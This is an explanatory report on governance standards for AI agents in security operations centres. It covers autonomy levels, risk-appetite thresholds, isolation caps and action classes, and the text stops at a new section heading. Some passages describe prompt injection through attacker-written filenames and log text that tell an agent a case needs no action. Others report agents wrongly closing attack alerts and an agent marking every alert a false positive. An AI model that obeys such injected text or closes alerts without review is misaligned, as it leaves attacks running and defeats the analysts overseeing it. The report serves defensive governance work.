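# Governance Standards for AI in Security Operations

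## What AI does in security operations and what a governance standard is

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Some organisations run their own SOC and others pay an outside firm. Monitoring software sends analysts an alert when something on the network looks wrong. Most alerts are harmless, and analysts have to find the few that point to a real threat before an intruder gets far.

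SOCs now hand part of this work to AI, mostly to systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some only write summaries, while others can cut a computer off the network or disable an employee's account, which stops someone from working if done by mistake. A governance standard is an organisation's set of binding internal rules on what an AI system may do and who may authorise it, on what evidence and with what checks.

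### One alert, from detection to recovery

A hypothetical company has 5,000 workstations and 300 servers. An employee in accounts opens an email attachment. A script hidden in the attachment starts a command-line tool and contacts an internet address that nobody at the company has used before.

Two kinds of software are likely to detect this. Endpoint protection, usually an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, runs on each workstation and server, records what programs do there, and can carry out orders such as isolating the machine. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers logs from across the network in one place. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a SIEM compares those logs with detection rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks unusual. In *2026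 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said that endpoint alerts trigger a response, and 78% said that automated SIEM alerts do.

The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real, which are urgent and which the analyst can close. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a preliminary review that confirms an incident has occurred and then estimates its severity and urgency.

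If the alert looks real, the analyst investigates how far the attack has got. This includes checking whether other employees received the same email, whether the script has copied a password, and whether anyone has used that password elsewhere. The work rarely proceeds step by step. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransomware case in which the analyst has to find the addresses that scanned the network, the files that someone downloaded, any code hidden in those files and how it was concealed, with each line of inquiry supplying only part of the timeline.

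Containment limits the damage while the attack is under way. Here an analyst would isolate the workstation so that it can reach only the SOC's tools, and would probably disable the employee's account until the password is changed. The team then deletes the malware and fixes the weakness that let it in. During recovery, the team restores the workstation from a clean copy, confirms that it works and reconnects it.

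All this takes time, which is the main reason for bringing in AI. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the security vendor Prophet Security. The average alert waited 55 minutes before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation took about 75 more (the medians were 23 and 45). The average organisation left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. The report compares the response times with an estimate by CrowdStrike, another security firm, that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread beyond the first machine. Prophet Security has a commercial interest in these findings, but even at the median times, an analyst would finish well after the average intruder had spread.

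### Where AI enters, and in what role

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations and collected 15 uses for language models, some already in use and others only imagined. For detection, about half the interviewees could imagine a model finding anomalies in raw logs, though they worried about the computing cost and about alarms depending on chance. One SOC had tried a model on more than 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filters, with good results. In triage, a model could compare a new alert with past ones and suggest a verdict. During investigations, models already translate plain-language questions into the SIEM's query language and explain logs from unfamiliar devices.

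AI is also used at the response stage. The chief information security officer (CISO) of an enterprise with more than 150,000 employees had automated part of the response to "impossible traveler" alerts, in which one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. After an incident, models draft the report. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, and models have improved a great deal since the earliest interviews, so some of the practitioners' doubts about the models' technical ability are probably outdated.

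For governance, the stage matters less than the role the AI has in it. Suppose the alert about the accounts workstation comes in:

- An AI that summarises sets out what happened and leaves the judgement to the analyst.
- An AI that recommends adds that the workstation should come off the network, and the analyst isolates it with a separate tool.
- An AI that acts with approval prepares the isolation order itself and sends it once a person agrees.
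- An AI that acts alone sends the order, and people look at it afterwards, if at all.

Standards often divide these roles further into autonomy levels. The step from recommending to acting with approval is larger than it looks, because an AI that only recommends needs no control over any machine, while one that acts with approval usually needs working access to the isolation tool. The approval step is then the network's only protection against a faulty or hijacked system.

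Practitioners disagree about how far to automate responses. One analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study thought automated response was too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument works for one office worker's account, but much less well for a server that hundreds of people depend on.

Closing an alert also counts as acting alone, although it changes nothing on any machine. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a wrong closure lets the attack proceed. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a live SIEM and gave AI systems 1,247 alerts to triage, 225 of them from an attack. Five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The researchers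 then built a design in which one agent challenges each proposed verdict and another requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts but sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

Those percentages may not carry over to a real SOC, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules. But because all six designs used the same underlying model, the comparison still shows that how a team arranges the AI's work can matter as much as which model it buys.

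### How an agent differs from a playbook

Automated response is older than language models. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform runs playbooks, which are prewritten sequences of response steps. For the accounts alert, a playbook might isolate the machine, open a ticket and notify the analyst on duty if endpoint protection rates the alert critical and the machine is a workstation. The same conditions produce the same steps every time, even when those steps are wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured platform may mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate systems, which disrupts services. So an organisation needs some rules for automated containment even if it uses no AI.

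An AI agent starts with a goal and a set of tools and works out the steps itself. In one widely used design, the model runs a search, reads the result and then chooses its next action. It might check an employee's sign-ins, then the email system, then stop, without anyone having set that order in advance. An agent can therefore follow an attack that no playbook author foresaw, but it can also stop too early. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs, and four of them closed at least 88% of the attack alerts when the agents' searches returned no records, even though an empty result shows only that one search found nothing.

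Some systems fall in between. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a workflow in which models choose some actions and interpret the results, but follow a more defined pipeline than a fully autonomous agent would.

An agent may also behave differently on the same input. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents produced between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs of a task, and inconsistency predicted failure. The tasks were general question-answering, so the rate in a SOC could be higher or lower. Either way, one successful trial is weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a playbook.

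An attacker can also write some of the text that the agent reads. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) notes that command lines, web addresses, filenames and email subjects can all contain such text. The attachment in accounts could have a filename stating that the file is an approved update and that the case needs no action. A logging service that works properly will copy those words exactly and pass them to the model. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore classes logs as untrusted input and compares the problem to prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model will read. A playbook that checks a filename against a list is not vulnerable to this.

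A reviewer can read a playbook before it goes live and know every action it can take, but nobody can do that with an agent. The organisation can instead restrict the agent's tools, test it many times and record what it does. Most of a governance standard consists of rules for doing these things.

### How much autonomy SOCs allow now

Crowley's survey for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, drew 444 responses. It found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined SOC workflow.

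The Prophet Security survey suggests that security teams are cautious about giving AI autonomy. Among teams using AI, 57% have a person review every verdict before closing the alert, 30% let the AI carry out low-risk actions alone, and another 13% let it carry out medium-risk actions too. No respondent allowed full autonomy. These percentages cover only the 40% of respondents who already run AI in their SOC, or about 100 people. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way.

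Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) is also a vendor report, but it surveys a much larger sample of more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries. The two sets of answers fit the four roles only roughly.

| Most that the AI may do | Kohgadai (teams already using AI) | Darktrace (all respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only triage | 13% | No such option |
| Recommend, with a person carrying out the action | 44% | 13% |
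| Act with approval | No such option | 70% |
| Take at least some actions alone | 43% | 14% |

The gap in the bottom row, 43% against 14%, is mostly due to the percentages covering different groups. Prophet Security's 43% covers only the respondents who said they ran AI in their SOC, and equals about 17% of all 250 people surveyed. That the 17% is close to Darktrace's 14% is partly luck, because only 40% of Prophet Security's respondents ran AI in their SOC, while nearly all of Darktrace's gave it some part in SOC decisions. Answers also varied by job title. In Darktrace's data, 18% of CISOs said that AI could act independently in their SOC, against 9% of threat analysts. The analysts are closer to the work, so some executives may not know what their systems are permitted to do.

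Other surveys had similar findings. Bromiley (2026), who works at Prophet Security, reports 536 responses from security and IT professionals in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*. In that survey, 39% used AI for automated incident response, but only 7% of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous. About two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected their team at least once in the past year. Torq, which sells security automation, reports in *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026) that 95% of respondents were confident in AI for remediation and 37% used it for that.

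None of these surveys is a random sample, and vendors were involved in most of them. Together they suggest that perhaps one SOC in six or seven lets AI take some actions alone, and that most of the others keep a person between the AI and the action.

### What a governance standard is

In an interview with Thurner and colleagues, a CISO asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" The possible answers were the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO and the vendor. A governance standard has to assign responsibility to one of them before a mistake happens.

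A company's leaders adopt its governance standard and can amend it, but they cannot waive a law. Staff who ignore the standard answer to their employer. A voluntary framework, such as the NIST guidance for organisations outside the US government, is advice that an organisation can choose whether to follow. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering automatic isolation of compromised machines and recommend that staff also be able to choose containment actions manually. Each organisation uses its standard to set which machines may be isolated, how many at once and on whose authority.

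A governance standard specifies who may turn on a product setting such as automatic isolation, for which machines and after what tests. The setting itself controls only what the software can do, though it is easy to mistake for a standard. Since 38% of Crowley's respondents use vendors' AI tools without customising them, many SOCs probably rely on the vendor's defaults instead of deciding these questions themselves.

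A policy on staff use of chatbots governs what people do, but it doesn't settle what an AI system with its own access to the network may do unattended. For example, one CISO in Thurner and colleagues' study had a policy that limited what data staff could enter into language models and forbade them to use unchecked output.

The invented company now has to settle exactly that. It plans to deploy an AI agent that reads each endpoint alert, searches the SIEM for related activity and can order endpoint protection to isolate any of the 5,300 machines. Alerts on which the agent takes no action stay in the analysts' queue, so the only power at issue is isolation. A wrongly isolated workstation idles one employee until someone reconnects it. A wrongly isolated server can idle hundreds, and the loss of the servers that handle sign-in could stop the whole company. Before the agent goes live, the company's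 standard has to answer these questions:

1. How much harm from the agent will the company's leaders tolerate, and what measurable limits follow from that?
2. Which machines may the agent isolate without approval, at what times and how many at once?
3. Who grants this authority, who can widen or withdraw it, and who answers for a wrong isolation?
4. Where a person must approve, what does that person see, and is there enough time to refuse?
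5. How does the SOC stop the agent, and how does it reconnect machines that the agent isolated by mistake?
6. What does the SOC record about each decision?
7. What must tests show before the agent can touch live machines, and what later evidence justifies giving it more authority or less?

Official guidance and law limit the answers a company may give. People disagree about whether it should settle all of them before it has an agent that works well.

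## Risk appetite: turning a board's tolerance for harm into limits

The invented company must first decide what harm it will tolerate, because the agent's other limits depend on that decision. Boards tend to state their tolerance in general terms, such as "we have a low appetite for disruption", but an agent that isolates machines needs it in numbers.

### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation's leaders choose to accept to pursue its aims. The main published definitions broadly agree. ISO Guide 73, the International Organization for Standardization's risk vocabulary, refers to the risk an organisation will "pursue or retain" (quoted in CMSWire's *Do You Know the Difference Between Risk Tolerance and Risk Appetite*). COSO, a US committee whose risk framework companies and federal agencies draw on, describes appetite as a guidepost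 for setting strategy.

Definitions of risk tolerance vary more. ISO uses the term for an attitude, an organisation's readiness to bear the risk that remains after it has taken precautions, whereas COSO defines it as the acceptable variation in performance around an objective, which can be measured. NIST's *risk tolerance* glossary page lists ten wordings from US government publications, several of which would fit risk appetite equally well. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), international guidance for banks and their supervisors, does not use the term, only "appetite" and "limits".

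To be of much use in configuring a machine, a risk tolerance must be a measurable limit that applies the risk appetite to one activity. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a company whose appetite statement requires email to work for "the large majority" of the day. The matching tolerance allows no interruption longer than five minutes during core hours.

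Risk capacity is the most risk an organisation could bear. The Financial Stability Board defines it for a bank as the maximum risk the bank can take on with its existing resources before it breaches its regulatory limits or its obligations to customers and others. Leaders choose their risk appetite, but it has to fit within this capacity, which depends on the organisation's money and operations. Suppose the invented company could lose $8 million in a quarter before it broke the terms of its bank loans, and a day without working sign-in would cost it $3 million. Three such days in one quarter would exceed its capacity. One employee's lost morning is far below that limit, and whether to accept 250 of those a year depends only on the company's appetite.

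### Why "low appetite for disruption" cannot configure a machine

Two engineers could both follow the board's instruction and choose opposite settings for automatic isolation. One could turn it off because every isolation causes some disruption, while the other could turn it on for all 5,300 machines to prevent the wider disruption that ransomware causes.

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) pairs several risk appetite statements with tolerances. A retailer wants to minimise disruption to its customer websites but lets regional managers permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. A university expects students to lose some laptops but has no appetite for losing sensitive data. It accepts the loss of up to 10% of the laptops, as long as nobody is allowed to store sensitive data on them.

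The example closest to a SOC is an internet provider with a low appetite for failing its service agreements. It has to install security patches by a deadline, since attackers could otherwise cause an outage, but it also has to test them, since a bad patch could cause one too. The provider's tolerance and the board's sentence about disruption both cover these two dangers, but the board's sentence doesn't specify how to trade one against the other.

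### Two kinds of harm, one of them silent

An agent that isolates machines can disrupt the business needlessly. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade press, gives a hypothetical but plausible example in which an agent sees suspicious activity on an administrator account and disables the account within moments. The account belongs to software that the company's revenue depends on, so disabling it causes an outage.

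The agent can also miss an attack, or let it continue while an alert waits for a person. According to the abstract of *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless.

Wrongly closed alerts should count as harm too, and they are much harder to detect than wrong isolations. An employee whose computer drops off the network calls the help desk within minutes, but nobody calls about a wrong closure, and the SOC may learn of it only when the intruder does something visible. A SOC that adjusts its agent in response to complaints will therefore keep making isolation harder to trigger. Missed attacks need their own tolerance and a way to measure them, such as having analysts re-examine a random sample of closed alerts.

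### The threshold for acting without approval

Let p be the probability that the activity behind an alert is malicious. The agent can isolate the machine at once or wait for a person to decide. If the activity is harmless, isolating the machine causes a loss C, which includes the lost work and the effort of reconnecting. If the activity is malicious, waiting causes an extra loss L before the person acts.

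| | Activity is harmless | Activity is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | C | 0 |
| Wait for a person | 0 | L |

The zeros mean only that the agent made the better choice, not that the attack did no damage. On average, isolating at once costs (1 − p) × C and waiting costs p × L. Isolating is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C < p × L

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the general form of this rule for any choice between two actions whose errors are not equally harmful. He points out that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

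The company has to estimate C and L for its own machines. A wrongly isolated workstation might idle one employee for four hours at $75 an hour and take $100 of help-desk time, so C is $400. For L, suppose that an alert waits about an hour for an analyst, and that in one real attack out of ten the intruder uses that hour to spread and does a further $200,000 of damage. L is then $20,000, and the agent should isolate the workstation when the probability of a real attack is above 400 / 20,400, or about 2%.

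If wrongly isolating a payment server stops $150,000 of business and waiting adds $100,000 to the cost of a real attack, the threshold is 150,000 / 250,000, or 60%. The threshold is higher than the workstation's because a wrongful isolation costs 375 times as much, while delay costs only five times as much.

These inputs are guesses, but the workstation's threshold stays low even if they are well off. If the true L were anywhere from $5,000 to $80,000, the threshold would lie between 7% and 0.5%. The same fourfold error in either direction would move the payment server's threshold between 86% and 27%. A rough estimate is therefore enough to justify isolating workstations automatically, but not enough to justify letting an agent isolate the payment server.

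The threshold also changes with the time of day. At three in the morning, with little business to interrupt and nobody in the SOC, the payment server's C might fall to $30,000 while its L rises to $270,000. The threshold would then be 10%.

L can also be wrong because it is measured from a different baseline than the other costs. Elkan warns against this mistake and finds it in a published set of loan data. A SOC would make it by setting L to the whole cost of a breach, say $2 million, instead of only the part that waiting adds. The workstation threshold would then drop to 0.02%, and the agent would cut people off on almost no evidence. The formula also assumes that approvers decide correctly once they look, which they don't always do.

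### The base rate, and why most isolations can be wrong

Whether an alert clears the 2% threshold depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one event in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector flags 99% of malicious events and only 0.1% of harmless ones. That sounds like an excellent detector. Out of a million events, 100 are malicious and it flags 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 1,099 alerts are real, or 9%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in one line:

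(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare an event is, and so expecting most alerts about it to be right. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to network defence, using a hypothetical site with a few tens of workstations that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Detecting more attacks does little to raise that percentage, because there are so many more harmless records that can trigger false alarms.

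Axelsson worried that people stop responding to an alarm that is usually false. Software that acts on every alert avoids this problem. A workstation alert has a 9% chance of being a real attack, well above the 2% threshold, so the formula favors automatic isolation. Isolating immediately on all 1,099 alerts costs the company about $400,000 in wrong isolations, while leaving them all for analysts costs about $2 million in delayed responses to the 99 real attacks. Automatic isolation is much cheaper, even though ten of every eleven isolations affect an employee who has done nothing wrong.

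The company should therefore limit total harm, in hours of lost work or wrong isolations per quarter, rather than require that "at least 95% of isolations must be correct." Many boards would probably sign the 95% rule, but refusing to isolate a workstation below 95% certainty makes sense only if waiting costs about $21, since 400 / (400 + 21) is 95%, and nobody at the company believes waiting costs so little. A limit on total harm restrains the agent without assuming an unrealistic cost of delay.

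Percentages are even more misleading for missed attacks. With attacks this rare, 99.99% of the events a detector ignored would be harmless even if it never raised an alarm. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse, since the absence of alarms looks reassuring whatever the miss rate. The useful measure is the share of real attacks that the system missed.

Employees may still not tolerate this. If the detector examines 10,000 events each working day, it produces about ten wrong isolations a day, or 2,500 a year at a cost of $1 million. Each of the 5,000 workstation users would lose half a day roughly every two years. Employees would accept that at some companies and revolt at others. The formula cannot predict their reaction because C does not include employees' resentment.

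A better option is to have the agent investigate before it acts. Suppose this lets it rule out nine in ten of the false alarms while recognising 95% of the real attacks. Per million events, it would wrongly isolate about 100 machines, costing $40,000, and leave five real attacks in the analysts' queue, costing another $100,000. The total cost would fall from $400,000 to $140,000, and nearly half of the isolations would be correct.

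These results assume that alerts the agent does not act on stay in the queue. If the agent closed them instead, and each attack nobody looked at cost $500,000 more than one contained at once, the five missed attacks would cost an extra $2.5 million. That is more than the cost of leaving every alert to the analysts. The company would save about 900 reviews, worth $90,000 if each takes $100 of an analyst's time. On these figures, closing an alert unseen saves money only when the chance of an attack is below about one in 5,000. An AI that is good enough to isolate workstations on its own can therefore still be far from good enough to close alerts without review.

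### Why expected cost is not enough

The calculation so far assumes that errors on different alerts are independent, but real errors often share a cause. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly isolating each of 3,000 workstations. If the errors are independent, it will wrongly isolate about three workstations and almost certainly won't isolate hundreds. If the errors all depend on one faulty detection rule, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it will isolate all 3,000 together. The expected cost is $1,200 in both cases, but in the second the company could face a bill of $1.2 million at once.

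Even that figure is probably too low, because the $400 estimate assumed that the help desk reconnects the employee within four hours. At 60 machines an hour, reconnecting 3,000 would take 50 hours. Security Boulevard also notes that an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times in minutes, where a person would make it once. The Financial Stability Board asks banks to allow for correlated and compounding risks when they set limits, and the same advice applies to security operations.

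The formula can account for this if the company applies it to the shared cause instead of to each machine. Either the new rule has found an outbreak on 3,000 workstations, or it is faulty and all 3,000 are fine. C is now at least $1.2 million. L does not grow in proportion, because an outbreak is one attack, not 3,000. If an hour's delay would add $5 million to the damage, the threshold is 1.2 / 6.2, or 19%, so a 9% chance of an attack, which is enough to justify isolating one workstation, is not enough to justify isolating all 3,000.

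The rule also requires the agent's probabilities, p, to be calibrated, meaning that of all the alerts it rates at 90%, about 90% turn out to be attacks. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the theoretical threshold is safe to use when the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. Elkan describes a common type of classifier that usually ranks cases in the right order but whose probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. He recommends finding the working threshold by experiment for such classifiers. A language model that writes "90% confident" in its report may also need a threshold found by experiment.

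Test data can distort p as well. Suppose the company tunes its agent on a set of alerts that is half attacks and half harmless, and the agent's 90% is accurate for that set. Alerts with that score then include nine attacks for every harmless one. In the live queue, where harmless alerts outnumber attacks by ten to one, they include about nine attacks for every ten harmless ones, so the true probability is 47%. Elkan gives a formula for this correction. The agent should still act on a workstation, because 47% is far above the 2% threshold, but it should now wait on the payment server.

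Attackers can also influence p. Someone who knows that the agent isolates workstations at low suspicion could shut the company's offices by emailing 3,000 employees a harmless file that resembles malware. A low threshold makes this attack easy. The base rate in last quarter's logs does not account for this risk, because nobody was trying to trigger the agent during that period.

Finally, averages are not a useful guide when losses could approach the limit of the company's capacity for loss. A long outage of the sign-in servers could breach the company's loan terms, and no number of small savings on workstations would make up for that. The company should not rely on the formula at all for those servers.

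### Caps per incident and per hour

Caps on the number of isolations deal with most of these problems because they hold even when the agent's probabilities are badly wrong. Security Boulevard recommends a maximum number of actions per hour and quarantines that expire automatically, but suggests no figures. A company can derive these figures from how much harm it will tolerate from a single fault.

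The hourly cap depends on how much the leaders will lose to one fault and how long staff need to stop it:

hourly cap = tolerable loss / (C × hours needed to stop the agent)

If the leaders accept $8,000 and the SOC might take two hours to notice a fault at night and stop the agent, the cap is 8,000 / (400 × 2), or ten workstations in any 60 minutes. The faulty rule from the earlier example would then isolate 20 workstations instead of 3,000. The cap should be well above normal activity, and here it is, because an agent that investigates first would isolate about two machines a day. Reaching ten in an hour would mean a serious attack or a serious fault, and the SOC would want to know about either.

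The cap per incident limits the damage from one misjudged case. Suppose nine in ten of the company's past incidents involved no more than five workstations. A cap of five lets the agent handle incidents of that size without a person, at a worst-case cost of $2,000 each, and leaves the remaining machines in any larger incident to a person. This cap would not stop a faulty rule that opens a new incident for every machine, so the company also needs the hourly cap. Neither cap would stop an agent that wrongly isolated nine machines an hour all day, so the company needs a limit on the quarterly total as well.

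Caps can delay containment. In a real outbreak on 200 workstations, which counts as one incident, the agent would isolate five and the other 195 would wait for a person. An attacker could also use up the hourly allowance with decoys before the real attack. An agent that reaches either cap should therefore page someone urgently and queue the remaining isolations for approval as a batch. This makes the caps much less harmful in an outbreak, provided that somebody answers the page.

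### A sample statement and its tolerances

The company's board might adopt this appetite statement:

> We accept brief interruptions to individual employees' work to stop attacks sooner. No AI system may interrupt payments, sign-in or any other shared service without a person's approval. An attack that continues because nobody looked at an alert is as much a failure as a needless interruption, so no AI system may close an alert that a person has not seen.

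The tolerances below turn the board's risk appetite into settings and measurements. All the figures follow from the invented costs and error rates above, so another company's figures would differ.

| What the company limits | Tolerance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability at which the agent may isolate a workstation alone | 10% | The formula gives 2%; the rest is a margin for poor calibration and provoked alarms |
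| Servers that the agent may isolate alone | None | High cost of error; losing sign-in could exceed the company's capacity |
| Workstations the agent may isolate alone, per incident | 5 | Costs at most $2,000 |
| Workstations the agent may isolate alone, in any 60 minutes | 10 | Costs at most $8,000 if staff stop a fault within two hours |
| Wrong workstation isolations per quarter | 75 | Costs $30,000; the company expects about 62 |
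| Time an employee stays wrongly cut off | 4 hours | The $400 estimate assumes it |
| Share of detected workstation attacks that the agent fails to isolate | 10% | The company expects 5% |
| Wait before an analyst opens an alert that the agent left | 1 hour | The $20,000 estimate assumes it |
| Alerts that the agent may close alone | None | An unseen attack costs far more than a review |

The 10% minimum is slightly above the 9% chance that an average alert is real, so the agent cannot isolate anything until its own investigation finds more evidence of a threat.

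Raising the minimum probability at which the agent isolates a machine reduces wrong isolations but leaves more attacks waiting for an analyst, and lowering it does the reverse. If the agent breaches the limits on both wrong isolations and missed attacks in the same quarter, no choice of minimum will bring it back within both. The company then needs better detection or a better agent. If it can get neither, NIST describes two options. The people who run the system can ask the managers above them to revisit the tolerance, or the company can avoid the risk altogether, which here would mean removing the agent's power to isolate machines on its own.

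## Action boundaries: what the AI may do without approval

The caps limit how many workstations the invented company's agent can isolate, but the agent also searches logs and writes notes in case files, and with the right connections it could disable accounts or erase email. An action boundary is the recorded limit on which actions the agent is authorized to take, on which systems, at what times and in what quantities. To set one, the company has to decide how independently the agent may take each kind of action.

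### Why autonomy belongs to an action

If the company gave the whole agent a single autonomy level that required approval, analysts would have to approve every log search as well as every isolation. At about 11 alerts a working day and 20 searches per alert, the searches alone would need about 220 approvals a day, which would take nearly four hours at a minute each. If the single level required no approval, the agent could search logs freely, but it could also isolate the payment server without anyone's approval.

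Researchers were studying this problem by 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on a ten-level scale, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) considers which functions to automate as well as how far. It distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, the company's agent could gather and analyse evidence automatically while a person still decides whether to isolate the machine.

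The best-known levels of automation come from self-driving cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). A level describes the driving feature in use, not the whole car, so the same car may need constant supervision in town but much less on a motorway. A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions it can handle, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

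*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) applies levels of this kind to the SOC. It proposes five, from manual to fully autonomous, and matches them to each task's complexity and risk and to how closely a person is involved. It criticises earlier schemes for treating autonomy as fixed or all-or-nothing. Its demonstration used a language-model assistant in a simulated network, so it is weak evidence about which level suits which task in a live SOC.

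Even setting one level of autonomy per task can be too coarse. Triage, for example, includes searching logs, which is nearly harmless, and closing alerts, which can let an attack continue unnoticed.

### Five levels and five classes of action

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix is a table for recording how much authority each security workflow gives its AI, with a separate level for each class of action within the workflow.

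| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person does the work without AI |
| L1, advisory | The AI recommends or drafts, and a person carries out every action |
| L2, supervised | The AI carries out each action once a person approves it |
| L3, conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles everything else |
| L4, independent | The AI acts alone, and a person reviews its actions afterwards |

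The five classes differ in what a mistake costs and whether anyone can undo it.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Looking at data | Searching sign-in logs |
| Write | Changing something that the AI can change back itself | Isolating a workstation |
| Send | Communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the AI | Emailing a customer |
| Spend | Committing money or other resources | Renting extra cloud computing |
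| Delete | Destroying something that the AI cannot restore itself | Erasing email from a mailbox |

Within one investigation, an agent might therefore read at L4, write at L2 and draft messages at L1. Its authority grows most between L2 and L3, because at L3 it starts to act without anyone approving the specific action.

When a command belongs to more than one class, the lowest of the relevant levels applies. Suppose the agent may isolate workstations at L3 but may only draft messages. If a vendor adds a command that isolates a machine and emails the employee's manager in one step, the agent can't use it without approval. The company should have the vendor split the command so that containment doesn't have to wait for someone to approve the email.

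The class of a script or playbook depends on what its code does when it runs. A script that reads files, emails a report and erases the originals needs permission to read, send and delete. If nobody can predict what a script will do, a person should inspect it and approve each run.

### Telling a write from a delete

Most containment actions are either writes or deletes, but a command's name doesn't reliably show which. The matrix classifies them by the changes they make in the system where they happen. An action is a write if the AI could reverse every one of those changes in that same system, with the authority it already has and without a saved copy. If the AI couldn't reverse one or more of them this way, the action is a delete.

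Isolating a workstation counts as a write because the agent can reconnect the machine through the same endpoint product. Switching off a firewall rule is also a write, but removing the rule is a delete.

Killing a process, or forcing a running program to stop, counts as a delete rather than a write because whatever the program held in memory is lost, even though the program can usually be restarted. This matters most when the program is an attacker's, since its memory may contain the only copy of a decryption key or the address of the attacker's server. A SOC could reasonably let an agent restart a frozen print service without approval but require approval before it kills suspected malware, although both are deletes.

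Quarantining a file also counts as a delete, even though it is meant to be reversible. The endpoint product moves the file into a store and erases it after a set number of days, so recovery depends on a saved copy. The test deliberately disregards saved copies because the file is lost if the store is full or misconfigured, and a team that had recorded the action as a write would have given the agent too much freedom. A working store is still a good reason to allow a higher level, but the action remains a delete.

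Granting someone access to a folder counts as a write because the AI can remove the permission later, but removing it does not recover anything the person copied in the meantime. The test is only whether the setting can be reversed, not whether its consequences can, so the class alone cannot determine the level.

### Blast radius and reversibility

Whether the AI may act without approval also depends on two judgements, blast radius and reversibility. Blast radius is how much damage a wrong action could do, from one user to the whole organisation. Reversibility here means whether someone can undo the action faster than the damage spreads.

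The payment server shows why the company needs both. Isolating the server or a workstation is a write, and one command reconnects either. But if the $150,000 of lost business builds up evenly over four hours, the company loses $625 for each minute the server is isolated. A mistake that staff correct in ten minutes costs $6,250, more than wrongly isolating 15 workstations does.

The time to undo an action also has to include the time until somebody notices the mistake:

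damage ≈ loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to undo)

Wrongly closing an alert is the extreme case of a mistake that is easy to undo but could go unnoticed for weeks. Closing an alert is classed as a write because anyone can reopen it with a click. Because of the possible delay, the company doesn't let the AI close alerts without approval, which is a stricter rule than the write class would suggest.

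Levels also don't measure how well an agent uses its authority. *The future of governing AI agents*, a post by the security vendor Elastic, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to triage alerts and marks every one as a false positive. The agent stays within its approved tier, so no approval step stops it, and only testing and monitoring would reveal the fault.

### SecODD: a boundary with four dimensions

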